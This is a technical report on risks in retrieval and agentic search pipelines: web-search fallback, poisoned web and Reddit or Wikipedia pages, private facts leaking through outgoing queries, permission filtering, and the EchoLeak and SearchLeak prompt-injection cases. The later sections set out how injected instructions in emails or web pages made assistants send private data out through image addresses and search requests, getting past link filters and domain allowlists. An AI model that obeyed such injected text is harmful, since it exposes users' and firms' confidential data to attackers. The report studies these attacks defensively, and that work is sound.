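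Refusing the weaker mode also loses more in retrieval than in TLS, because the open web contains facts that the corpus lacks, including Cedar's breach. An old version of TLS delivers the same web page with less protection. An attacker also needs less access in retrieval, since anyone can publish a web page, whereas the attackers in Alashwali and Rasmussen's model must be able to intercept traffic between the two parties.

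### How often a question reaches the web

In Yalavarthi's reproduction of CRAG, the evaluator graded 379 of 1,385 PopQA questions Ambiguous (27.4%) and 252 Incorrect (18.2%). The original design searches the web after either verdict, so it would have gone outside the corpus for 45.6% of the questions. Yalavarthi's pipeline searched less often because it used Wikipedia only after an Ambiguous verdict.

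This rate may not hold elsewhere. The test questions are about obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month, and this probably raises the rate. But the evaluator was trained on other PopQA questions, which probably lowers it.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions outside the evaluator's domain, the evaluator graded 88.3% of questions Ambiguous, which triggers a web search. Yalavarthi kept the PopQA thresholds, while Yan and colleagues used 0.5 and −0.91 for this set. Raising the lower threshold to −0.91 would only turn some Ambiguous verdicts into Incorrect ones, which also trigger a web search. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.5 would have avoided the search only for questions whose best passage scored between 0.5 and 0.59. Using a grader in a new field can thus turn the fallback into the normal route. An operator who monitored only accuracy might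 not notice, because Phi-3-mini still answered 85.2% of the science questions correctly, mostly from its own knowledge.

An outsider can partly predict which questions will make the system search outside the corpus. On PopQA, the most common verdict was Correct for questions about countries, sports and occupations, and Ambiguous for those about authors, composers, film directors and genres.

A planner adds more chances to leave. If each sub-query falls back with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of $n$ does so is

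$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.456$ and three sub-queries, this is 84%. The true figure would be lower because sub-queries about one subject tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, complex questions may regularly trigger the fallback in a pipeline that seldom uses it for a single search.

### What one unreliable page does

Web results contain poor sources even when nobody is attacking. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 8,933 top-ranked results for typical user queries and found that 380 (4.3%) came from content farms and similar low-credibility sites. If such pages were spread evenly, a fallback that reads five results would read at least one about 20% of the time. The researchers also asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without web search. Search changed the agent's yes-or-no position in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unverified treatment.

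Their main experiment tested how agents respond when a search returns an unreliable page. They built 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful output and indirect prompt injection. Each case paired a harmless user question with one unreliable website written by GPT-4.1-mini. They added this website to the end of five real search results. If the agent searched more than once, the site appeared only after the first search. They tested 17 models and ran each case three times. They counted an attack as successful if a checking model found the intended harm in the answer.

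The attack's success rate depended heavily on how the agent searched. With GPT-4.1-mini, it was 90.5% when the system searched once with the user's exact words, 77.8% when the model could choose its own searches, and 57.4% in a deep research design that reviewed its findings and searched again. CRAG's fallback is most like the single-search design, where the average across all 17 models was 63.1%. CRAG would also filter the pages for relevance, but these sites were written to be relevant.

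The choice of model mattered just as much. In the one-search arrangement, attack success rates ranged from 18.4% to 90.5%. When models chose their own searches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of any configuration, 4.6%, and GPT-5 never followed an injected instruction but still passed on other kinds of bad content. Misinformation was the most effective of the five risks overall. These are 2025 models. The results agree with the later tests of graders, in which resisting commands did not make a model better at rejecting false evidence.

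The percentages are not estimates of how often deployed systems fail. Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if its website had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, which raises the rates. They also allowed only one misleading website per question and did not ask for it to be persuasive, which may lower them.

Two defences were also tested in the one-search arrangement. A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites did little, but a separate check by GPT-4.1-mini removed 44.2% of the planted sites and roughly halved the attack's success rate. The same model could therefore recognise many bad pages when that was its only task, yet it relied on them when writing an answer.

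A false page can do more damage at the top of the results. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four fictional webs with 15,476 articles in total, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. When they placed one false article first in the results of the first search, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. True articles remained available and the agent could use up to 100 rounds of tool calls, but the agents tested rarely searched further when sources conflicted. GPT-5 did much better in SafeSearch. The false page's rank may explain the difference, but the fictional subjects may also explain it, because a model with no prior knowledge of a subject has less basis for rejecting a confidently written article.

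### Wikipedia and other pages that anyone can edit

CRAG's safeguard for F6 is to prefer authoritative pages such as Wikipedia's. This should help against content farms and newly published pages, which have to compete with established sites. But it is only a preference. A small firm like Cedar may have no Wikipedia article, and the pipeline then reads whatever else the search returns.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025), a proposed defence for web search, similarly assumes that higher-ranked documents are harder for an attacker to poison. This is reasonable if the attacker has to get a new page to the top of the results, but not in WARP, where the attacker edits pages that agents already retrieve.

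Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested WARP in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* by running 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and local restaurants, through three research agents that used GPT-4o-mini to write their reports. For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page, often a Reddit thread, that the agent retrieved most frequently. They then added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to that page's entry in the search results.

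| Agent | Edited page came back | Report cited it | Report named the invention | Report named it, when the page came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The last column contains the range usually quoted for WARP, 38% to 51%. The paper's abstract describes it as the share of reports that cited the edited page, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. The detailed results show that it is the share of reports that named the invention, among runs that retrieved the edited page. Across all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the page and 22% to 37% named the invention.

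The agents saw only a search snippet of about 25 words, so the 13 added words were a large part of it. Zhang and colleagues also tested whole Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of up to three. The added text was at most 4% of what the agent retrieved, but the reports still named the invention in 18% to 31% of all runs. The researchers chose the pages from the agents' own search records, which a real attacker would not have. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, one agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

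Zhang and colleagues count Wikipedia among the user-written sites because an attacker can edit its articles directly. CRAG's preference for Wikipedia therefore steers its fallback towards a site that is both authoritative and editable. How much this matters depends on how long false edits last. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this, and most of their targets were Reddit pages, but they cite an editor of Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of invented articles on Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade. Errors seem most likely to survive on pages with few readers, such as those on the obscure subjects in PopQA's test questions.

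Excluding all user-written sites would protect against such edits to those sites. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, including Wikipedia and Reddit, Co-STORM used 10.2 web pages per question instead of 12.5, and the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score does not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. Blocking these sites also does not stop an attacker who has broken into a newspaper's website.

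### What the alternatives cost

The simplest alternative is to answer from the corpus whatever the verdict. When Yan and colleagues made CRAG treat every verdict as Correct, so that it never used the web, its accuracy on PopQA fell by only 2.5 points with one answering model and 3.1 with another. Using only the web for every question lowered accuracy by 7.9 and 11.3 points.

Yalavarthi's results on outside search are not quite consistent. A Wikipedia lookup raised accuracy on the Ambiguous questions by 3.7 points, which should have raised overall accuracy by about a point, but he reports overall accuracy 1.2 points lower with the lookup than without it.

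However, results on PopQA understate the value of searching the web, because its corpus already consists of Wikipedia passages. For the supplier question, a system that searched only the corpus could never find Cedar's breach.

A pipeline can also abstain by telling the user it cannot answer. Abstaining lowers coverage, which *Sufficient Context* (2024) defines as the share of questions on which the model does not abstain. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) gives figures for CoRM-RAG, which has a component trained to judge the risk of relying on the evidence. The table converts these figures into shares of all questions and adds a calculation from Yalavarthi's counts for a version of CRAG that answers only after a Correct verdict.

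| System and rule | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRM-RAG, always answers | 100% | 52.6% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| CoRM-RAG, skips the least confident fifth | 80% | 62.0% | 49.6% | 30.4% |
| CoRM-RAG, skips the least confident half | 50% | 78.0% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| CRAG without web search, always answers | 100% | 54.4% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
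| CRAG, answers only after Correct | 54.4% | 78.1% | 42.5% | 11.9% |

Abstaining on every question that CRAG would send to the web removes about 34 points of wrong answers and 12 points of right ones. That tradeoff suits a firm about to renew a contract better than a service that people use to settle trivia. The benefit also depends on which signal triggers abstention. In the CoRM-RAG tests, abstaining based on an ordinary relevance model's scores hardly improved accuracy.

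Models also don't abstain reliably. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the game Minecraft, 300 of which concerned features added after the corpus date. Compared with no retrieval, a single search made models more likely to say they lacked the answer in 38 of 40 configurations. Letting them search the same corpus up to two more times made this less likely in 30 of the 40, and raised average accuracy on the answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Adding retries to avoid searching the web may therefore make a pipeline worse at recognising when to abstain.

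Some models said that something did not exist when they could only have known that their sources did not mention it. One made this mistake when asked about a new type of horse armour. The same mistake would be dangerous in the supplier example, where a model might report that Cedar has had no breach because the wiki records none. Even a proper abstention would help somebody who wants to hide the breach, since the employee still wouldn't learn about it.

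If the system asks the user before searching the web, it can still answer the question, and the user can decide whether to reveal the query to a search company. But if it needed the web as often as it does on PopQA, it would interrupt the user on nearly half of all questions, and users would probably start approving the requests without reading them. In an automated process with nobody to ask, the system would have to abstain.

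Answering with labelled web evidence preserves the most coverage, but it leaves the false page's content in the answer for the reader to judge. The label has to be separate from the answer's text because an answer based on a bad page looks normal. In the SafeSearch tests where models chose their own searches, a model rated the answers' helpfulness at an average of 92.2 out of 100 with the unreliable site present and 91.4 without it.

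CRAG would need to keep the two kinds of text separate to produce such a label. The answer to the supplier question could then attribute Cedar's start date to the contracts index and the May breach to a trade-press report from the web. The employee could then call Cedar to check before anyone cancels the contract.

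## What outgoing searches reveal

The fallback search that found Cedar's breach also sent information out of the firm on flow F5, without any attack or malfunction. The query, "Cedar backup storage data breach since January 2025", contained a name and a date that the planner had taken from private contracts.

Commercial products build queries in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and may send more specific ones after reviewing the results. It may also add facts from saved memories, so a search for nearby restaurants can include the user's city and the word "vegan". According to OpenAI documentation quoted in *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a security researcher's post on the blog Embrace The Red, information from connected apps, such as the user's email, can also inform web searches.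 An ordinary search can therefore leak personal information even without a hostile document written to force a leak.

### Who can see a query

The harm depends on who receives the query and whether they can link it to the firm.

| Observer | What they receive | What they could learn in the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Search provider | The text and time of each query, and the account or network address that sent it | The firm is checking Cedar, and January 2025 matters for some reason |
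| Intermediary, such as an AI vendor, search proxy or browser extension | The same text, and in an AI vendor's case often the documents behind it | The same, or the contracts themselves |
| Operator of an outside or compromised search tool | Whatever the planner puts in its search request | The same as the search provider |
| Network observer, such as an internet provider | The domains visited, with times and amounts of data | Someone at the firm visited Cedar's website and several security news sites |
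| Owner of a visited website | The page requested and the requester's network address | Cedar could notice that a customer had opened its breach notice |

Read-only tools can still leak data. Embrace The Red found that ChatGPT accepted a custom connector only if it offered exactly two functions, "search" and "fetch". Neither can change or delete anything, but every search sends its text to whoever runs the connector.

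An intermediary can also hide the firm's identity from the search engine. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* lists what the company removes before it passes queries to Bing, including account identifiers, session identifiers and network addresses. Bing then receives the Cedar query from OpenAI and can't tell which customer asked, unless the query itself names the firm. OpenAI still knows who asked. A firm that runs its own pipeline with its own search account doesn't have this protection.

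### How harmless queries combine

On its own, the Cedar query reveals little. Many people might look up a storage company's breaches, and "since January 2025" could just mean "recently". But suppose the wiki had contained no notes on any of the three suppliers. The planner would then have sent three web queries:

- Alder backup storage data breach since March 2022
- Birch backup storage data breach since June 2024
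- Cedar backup storage data breach since January 2025

Contracts, unlike general curiosity, explain why each company has its own start date. An observer who sees all three queries can therefore infer who the firm's suppliers are and when each contract began. A check that examined the queries one at a time could reasonably have allowed them all.

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information reveal more together than separately. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this effect in research agents.

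### The MosaicLeaks tasks

The benchmark has 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which one answer supplies a term for a later question. The private documents are synthetic files from three invented companies, and the public ones come from a fixed collection of web pages. Of the chains, 790 need both kinds of document, 207 need only private ones and four need only public ones. The average chain has 2.2 questions that need private documents and 1.2 that need public ones.

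One chain of questions concerns MediConn Solutions, an invented healthcare company. The first question is what share of its computing infrastructure had moved to the cloud by early 2025, and the second is in which month it reached that 70% milestone. The third, the only one that needs the web, is which technology company disclosed a state-sponsored attack in the same month a year earlier.

The agent plans its searches, chooses documents, reads them and decides whether it can answer. The observer is another language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, which receives the agent's web queries for one task in order. It has no access to the private documents, the internal searches, the agent's reasoning or its answers. From the queries, it attempts three things:

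- Intent leakage: it guesses which questions the agent is researching.
- Answer leakage: it answers specific questions about the private documents. This slightly overstates the danger, since a real observer would not have the questions.
- Full-information leakage: it states true private facts with no questions to guide it.

The same model judges the guesses against the real questions and a list of private facts. The main measure, privacy leakage, is the share of runs in which at least one answer or stated fact was fully or partly right. This share includes partial matches, so it can exceed the sum of the second and third rates, which count only full matches.

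Gurung and colleagues tested six openly available models on 344 chains. The last column shows privacy leakage when the planner's prompt also included a warning that outsiders might see its web queries.

| Model | Whole chain correct | Privacy leakage | Intent | Answer | Full information | Privacy leakage with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 63.6% | 9.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
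| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.9% | 42.2% | 21.8% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 39.6% | 53.8% | 17.5% | 14.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 33.4% | 45.8% | 15.4% | 10.4% | 27.2% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 19.1% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 17.9% |

The warning nearly eliminated leakage for Gemma4-31B and made no difference for StepFun-3.5-Flash. It worked mainly by reducing the number of web searches, and the wording of the remaining queries changed little.

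These rates come from tasks designed to provoke leaks. When generating questions, the researchers discarded many that a model could research without using the previous answer, which was often private. The observer also receives all of a task's queries already separated from other traffic. However, it sees only one task at a time, whereas a real search provider can collect a firm's queries for years.

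The example queries suggest that many of the leaks were unnecessary. In the MediConn chain, the untrained Qwen3-4B searched the web for MediConn's cloud migration figures, which were in the company's own files. That query revealed what the agent was researching and had little chance of finding the answer. The model's queries for the one public question did not mention MediConn. Across the test set, 42.9% of the model's web queries named the company.

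### Task performance and leakage

In their review, Luo and colleagues summarise this benchmark as showing that agents that perform tasks better tend to leak more. The model comparison only partly supports this. Among the five weaker models, leakage rises steadily with the share of chains answered correctly, but Gemma4-31B answered the most chains correctly and leaked the least.

The link is clearer when training changes a single model. Gurung and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning, first rewarding only good research steps, such as finding the right document. They then repeated the training with an added penalty for leakage, a method they call Privacy-Aware Deep Research (PA-DR).

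| Model and training | Whole chain correct | Privacy leakage | Web queries per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, task reward only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, PA-DR | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 7.4% | 0.7% | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, task reward only | 16.7% | 18.8% | 3.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, PA-DR | 18.9% | 3.7% | 5.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, untrained | 0.9% | 25.9% | 4.3 |
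| OLMo-3-7B, task reward only | 6.9% | 43.9% | 4.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B, PA-DR | 16.9% | 9.0% | 4.0 |

Rewarding only task performance increased leakage in all three models, and adding the penalty reduced it without substantially lowering accuracy. The untrained Gemma-3-4B leaked the least, but only because it hardly searched the web. With PA-DR, it made more web queries than after task-only training but leaked much less, so leakage depends on how queries are worded as well as how many there are.

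The penalty comes from a classifier that estimates the probability $P$ that a list of queries leaks private information. Let $w_i$ be the batch of web queries from one planning step, and $W_i$ that batch together with the earlier ones from the current and previous questions. The training computes two costs and applies the larger:

$$c_{\text{direct}} = \max(0,\; P(w_i) - 0.5)$$

$$c_{\text{mosaic}} = \max\big(0,\; P(W_i) - \max(P(W_i \setminus w_i),\; 0.5)\big)$$

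The direct cost penalises a batch of queries that leaks by itself, and the mosaic cost penalises a batch that makes the accumulated queries more revealing. Suppose the earlier queries have a leak probability of 0.4, the new batch alone has 0.3, and all of them together have 0.8. The direct cost is zero and the mosaic cost is 0.3, so the planner is penalised only for what the combined queries reveal. Leakage was 15.1% when Qwen3-4B was trained with only the direct cost, 14.5% with only the mosaic cost, and 6.5% with the full method.

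After PA-DR training, 16.8% of Qwen3-4B's web queries named the company. The share containing a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. In the MediConn chain, the model's only query about the migration was a general one about cloud trends in healthcare technology. Its internal searches rose from 4.9 to 7.8 per chain.

The training hides facts better than it hides the subject of the research. Gurung and colleagues used a different observer, Claude Opus 4.7, to examine queries from 100 of the chains. It found privacy leakage in 52.0% of the untrained model's runs and 14.3% of the PA-DR model's. But the observer could work out the subject of the research in 96.3% of runs before training and 75.7% after. The method therefore offers limited protection if the firm wants to keep its interest in Cedar secret.

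### Inferring the question from the sites visited

An observer can learn something about a question without reading any queries. Encryption hides search text and page contents, but an internet provider can often see which domains a computer contacts. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tested how much those domains reveal about an agent that runs on the user's own machine.

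Research agents are unusually exposed because they may contact 70 to 140 domains in a short time to answer one question. The attacker first runs a similar agent on their own questions and records the domains it visits for each one. They then give a language model five of these examples, along with the domains from the target's session, and ask it to reconstruct the target's question.

A reconstruction can use different words and still reveal what the user wanted, so Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4 rate its similarity to the original question on four aspects, from 0 to 1. With the agent GPT-Researcher and 20 test questions, the reconstructions averaged 0.77 for the user's goal, 0.74 for the type of source, 0.52 for the meaning of the specific subject and 0.64 for its level of detail. The abstract reports this as recovering "over 73%" of the functional and domain knowledge in a prompt, but the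 figures are average similarity ratings and do not mean that the attack recovered 73% of the questions. The scores stayed well above zero even when only 2% of the domains were visible, with the goal still at 0.35.

Knowing the exact times of the visits gave no consistent benefit. Knowing the full page addresses raised a separate similarity rating from 0.42 to 0.60. Encryption normally hides these addresses from an internet provider, but a search proxy or browser extension may have them.

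Jeong and colleagues also simulated a week of browsing by invented people, each with 32 recorded traits. After seven sessions, the attack typically estimated 12 to 14 of these traits with a similarity above 0.7, and up to 19 for some people. It scored highest on whether someone had health insurance (0.98) and on veteran status (0.90). Most people probably share the same answer on these two traits, so guessing the common answer might score nearly as well. The researchers also deliberately wrote some of each person's traits into the questions.

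They tested two kinds of defence. Running five decoy questions alongside the real one lowered the score for the user's goal from 0.77 to 0.57, but required five extra research tasks. Using about a tenth of the usual domains lowered it to 0.61 and hardly changed a model's rating of the reports, which suggests that many of the visits added exposure without improving the answer.

The attack assumes that the user is not using a virtual private network (VPN) and that domain name lookups are unencrypted. A VPN hides the domains from the internet provider but reveals them to the VPN operator. If an AI company runs the agent on its own servers, the user's internet provider cannot see the agent's browsing, but the AI company can.

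### Testing the remedies on the supplier question

The table applies each remedy to the search for Cedar's breach.

| Remedy | What leaves the firm | Does the pipeline find the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cedar's name and the contract date | Yes |
| Rewrite the query without the date | Cedar's name | Yes, and it compares the dates internally |
| Rewrite it without the name or date | An interest in breaches at storage companies | Only if the results include Cedar |
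| Search the web before reading the contracts | The same general interest | Only if the results include Cedar |
| Check each query against a policy | The original query, or nothing | Only if the check allows the query |
| Search a local copy of breach reports | Nothing about this question | Yes, if the copy covers Cedar and is recent enough |

Removing the date is worthwhile because the planner needs it only to decide whether the breach happened during the contract, and it can do that after the results arrive. Removing Cedar's name is harder because the name is both sensitive and essential to the task. *Need to Know* (2026), a method for rewriting requests before they go to an outside model, evaluates a rewrite on whether it leaks sensitive details and whether it keeps the essential ones.

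Automatic redaction cannot make that distinction. Gurung and colleagues tried a filter that removed the company's name and any other named item that had already appeared in the private documents. For the untrained Qwen3-4B, this cut privacy leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% without reducing accuracy. Removing every named item cut leakage further, to 3.8%, but lowered the share of correct chains from 48.7% to 42.5%. The first filter worked well partly because the tasks were designed to be solvable without leaking. In the supplier example, that filter would delete "Cedar" and probably the date, leaving a query about storage breaches in general.

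Doing all public searches before any private ones gives a firmer guarantee. *Reasoning over Public and Private Data in Retrieval-Based Systems* (Arora, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) derives this order from the Bell–LaPadula model, which government agencies have widely used to control access to files at different security levels. Under that model, people cannot read material above their clearance or write secret material to a less secret place. A web query based on a private contract would break the second restriction. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* recommends the same order, with web access switched off in the private stage.

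The guarantee covers the contents of private documents, but not confidential information in the user's question. It also has to hold for the whole conversation. If the employee asks a follow-up question after the private stage, the planner still has the contracts in its history, so a new web search could leak them.

The fixed order prevents the private names from guiding the public search. The pipeline would have to search for storage-company breaches generally, and the results might not include a small firm such as Cedar. Arora and colleagues found that the systems they tested lost more than 19% of their performance when the order protected private documents, and 57% under constraints that protected the user's question. Those systems were from 2022, and better planners may lose less, but they would still lack the private names when searching publicly.

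A policy check lets the planner use private documents first, then inspects each query before it is sent. OpenAI suggests using a language model for this and provides a sample prompt, with which the model receives one tool call and returns "block" or "allow". The prompt limits blocking to attempts to change a model's behaviour, leak hidden context or exfiltrate data. The Cedar query looks like an ordinary search, so the check would probably pass it. Because the prompt contains only one call, the check also can't detect that three supplier queries together reveal more than a single query does.

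The classifier from PA-DR is closer to what such a check would need, since it receives the accumulated queries and the relevant private facts. On test data, it caught 76.3% of the leaking query lists, and 37.5% of its alarms were false. Without this training, the same model flagged almost everything. Even an accurate check might allow the queries on Alder and Birch but block the one on Cedar because it came last and completed the list. The supplier that actually had a breach would then go unchecked.

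Searching a local copy removes F5 for the question. Arora and colleagues considered it infeasible to give each user a copy of the public web, which takes up terabytes and constantly changes. OpenAI says ChatGPT's restricted workspace modes may use cached web results instead of live searches. This can keep the query from an outside search provider, although OpenAI still receives it.

A firm could, however, check its suppliers without searching the whole web by downloading a breach register or a trade-press feed every night and searching the copy internally. The publisher would learn that the firm subscribes, but not which companies it looks up. The copy would lack Cedar's notice if the feed didn't cover it, and a breach announced this morning wouldn't appear until tonight's download.

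### Questions that require some disclosure

Some private values are needed only to interpret a public document, while others are needed to find it. The contract date is needed only for interpretation, so it never has to leave the firm. Cedar's name is needed for the search whenever the information exists only on a live website. If the employee asks whether Cedar's service is down right now, someone outside the firm has to receive a request that identifies Cedar.

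The firm can still obscure why it is asking by sending the same query about twenty storage companies, including its own three suppliers, and discarding the results it doesn't need. An observer would learn that the firm is interested in the industry but could not easily pick out its suppliers. This takes twenty searches instead of three, and it works only because the other companies are plausible suppliers.

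Arora and colleagues describe a search that is harder to disguise, in which an employee asks whether any company has released a product similar to one the firm is designing. The search term is a description of the unannounced product. A vaguer description reveals less but returns less similar products, and decoy searches would have to describe convincing designs. Unless the firm has a local catalogue to search, it must reveal something about the design to get a useful answer.

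## Permissions, caches and memory

A web query can reveal when Cedar's contract began only because the pipeline has already read the contract. In the supplier example, the employee who asked was allowed to read it. If a trainee who is allowed to read the wiki but not the contracts index asks the same question, the planner still searches for contracts on its own (F2), and the results depend on whose access rights the search uses.

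### Whose authority a sub-query carries

The simplest design gives the pipeline a service account, a login that belongs to the application rather than a person. This account must be able to read every document that any user might need. If a trainee asks about contracts they aren't allowed to read, a pipeline that searches with the service account alone will still retrieve them, and the answer may include their dates. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority acts for someone with less, without checking whether that person is entitled to the result, and it can happen even when nobody is attacking the system.

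Telling the model not to discuss contracts is a weak remedy, because the text would already be in its context and a differently worded question might get the model to reveal it. The system has to check permissions before the retriever returns a passage.

A fixed pipeline needs only one such check, but the supplier run made five searches, and each needed its own. Suppose the programmer attached the trainee's identity only to the first search. The contracts index correctly returns nothing, the router classifies this as a poor result, and the planner rewords the query and searches again. If that retry uses only the service account, it returns all three contracts despite the first check.

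Direct lookups are easier to overlook. Search results often include an identifier for each document, which a pipeline can use to open the full text. If a wiki page contains the file number of Cedar's contract, the planner may be able to request the file without searching, and a filter that covers only searches will not block the request.

According to Microsoft, Azure's agentic retrieval repeats the entire query process for each sub-query, so a filter inside that process applies to all of them. Software between the application and the search service can still lose the user's identity. Mastra, a framework for building agents, offers a tool that forwards a user ID to Amazon's retrieval service. The developer can set a default ID, which the forwarded ID overrides, so a request without an ID would presumably run as the default user. If agentic retrieval fails, the tool switches to a single ordinary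 search, which needs the same ID.

### How two current services filter documents

Azure AI Search takes two credentials with each request, as Microsoft's *Query a knowledge base using the retrieve action or MCP endpoint* explains. One lets the application use the service, and the other is a token that identifies the user. For indexed sources, the service copies each document's permissions into the index along with its text. When a query arrives, it looks up the user's groups and adds a filter based on them to the query. For some other sources, including SharePoint when searched remotely, it uses the user's token to query the source directly.

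Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base, became generally available in June 2026. It plans queries and evaluates interim results, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes how it filters SharePoint documents in two stages. It first selects documents using the permissions it copied during its last crawl, then checks with SharePoint whether the user still has access to each one.

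| | Azure AI Search (May 2026 preview) | Amazon Bedrock, SharePoint source |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies the user | An access token | An email address from the application |
| Effect of a change in permissions | Takes effect after a lag of unstated length | Usually takes effect within about two minutes |
| If the permission check itself fails | The service returns an error | The service silently omits the documents |

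Amazon's live check uses the application's own broad SharePoint permission, so the service is still a deputy, but it checks the user's rights before acting. It cannot verify that the application has supplied the right email address. AWS therefore warns that its filtering "is not authorization" and that the application must authenticate users itself. The address has to come from the login session, because if the planner could fill it in, a retrieved page might cause it to enter the finance director's address instead.

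Azure filters results from an indexed source by user permission only if the operator turned on permission copying when creating that source. Otherwise, it returns unfiltered results even when the request includes a user token, and the operator has to recreate the source to fix this. Filtering by sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" also depends on setup. Azure searches passages rather than whole documents, so the filter works correctly only if the operator copies the label to every passage.

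Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a query lacks the user token. The guide to querying a knowledge base warns that results from permission-enabled sources come back unfiltered. But according to Microsoft's page on query-time access control, such a request has returned no protected documents since November 2025. Two earlier preview versions returned everything to an application with a valid service key. Both pages cover the May 2026 preview, so one may be out of date, and an operator should test how the service handles a missing token before relying on it. Permission enforcement and query planning are both preview features, which Microsoft does not recommend for production use.

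A correct permission filter can cause errors in a pipeline that falls back to web search. The trainee's search of the contracts index correctly returns nothing. But the router cannot distinguish a document that the user may not read from one that does not exist, so it may search the web for information that the firm already has. The answering model may even report that the firm has no backup-storage suppliers. The service could notify the planner that it had withheld some documents, but this would reveal that they exist, and sometimes their existence is confidential.

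### Outside text and private documents in one context

Contracts can leak even when permissions work perfectly. When the original employee, who is allowed to read the contracts, asks the question, the model's context contains private contracts alongside web pages by strangers. If one of those pages contains an instruction to send the contract terms somewhere, the model has the terms and may have a way to send them. Unlike the leaking queries in the previous section, which need no attacker, this attack lets an outsider choose what data leaves and where it goes.

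Researchers at Aim Security found such a flaw, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a user's emails, files and chats. Their account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), describes an attack that began with one email from outside the victim's company. The victim did not have to open it or click on anything. Copilot retrieved the email when the victim later asked an ordinary work question.

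| Step | Flow | Protection that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves the outsider's email | F3 | A classifier that should have blocked injected instructions |
| The model reads the email together with internal documents | F8 | None separated the two |
| The answer includes an image whose web address contains private data | F9 | A filter that removes outside links |
| The victim's browser requests the image, and a Microsoft service relays the request to the attacker | F9 | A list of domains from which the page may load images |

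The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had retrieved. It could work even if every document permission was correct, because the victim was entitled to read all the documents. Ravia compares the model to a privileged program that a less privileged one uses to reach protected resources. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the sender of the email in the trainee's place. Here, though, checking the user's rights does not help, because Copilot was acting for an authorised user.

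Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, according to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May, and had fixed the flaw by the time Aim published on 11 June. The fix was on Microsoft's side, so customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, and Ravia knew of none. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also reports no attacks outside the research, but cites Aim for this. The evidence that no customers were affected therefore comes only from Microsoft and Aim, and Aim would not have seen Microsoft's internal logs.

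A similar flaw appeared a year later in the same product's enterprise search function. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack that needed one click on a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained a prompt, so the instruction entered with the question (F1) rather than in a retrieved document. Copilot then searched the victim's mail, calendar and files with the victim's full access rights. As in EchoLeak, the data leaked through the address of an image. Microsoft's protection against this ran only after the response was complete, but the browser displayed the response as it arrived.

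Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of 4 June, rates the flaw critical, with a base score of 6.5 out of 10. It lists no known exploitation and describes the flaw as fully mitigated, with no action required from customers.

In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser contacted only a domain on Microsoft's approved list. EchoLeak used a Teams service and SearchLeak used Bing, both of which would fetch a web address supplied in the request. A list of approved domains therefore gives little protection if any service on it forwards requests to other domains.

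### Search tools as a way out

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both needed a browser to display the answer. If a pipeline can open web pages, an attacker can extract data through F5 even if nobody reads the answer. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent with a tool for retrieving web pages and a company knowledge base containing a secret about an invented "Project Alpha". A user asked the agent to summarise a blog post, which contained hidden instructions to look up the secret and include it in a second web request to the researchers' server.

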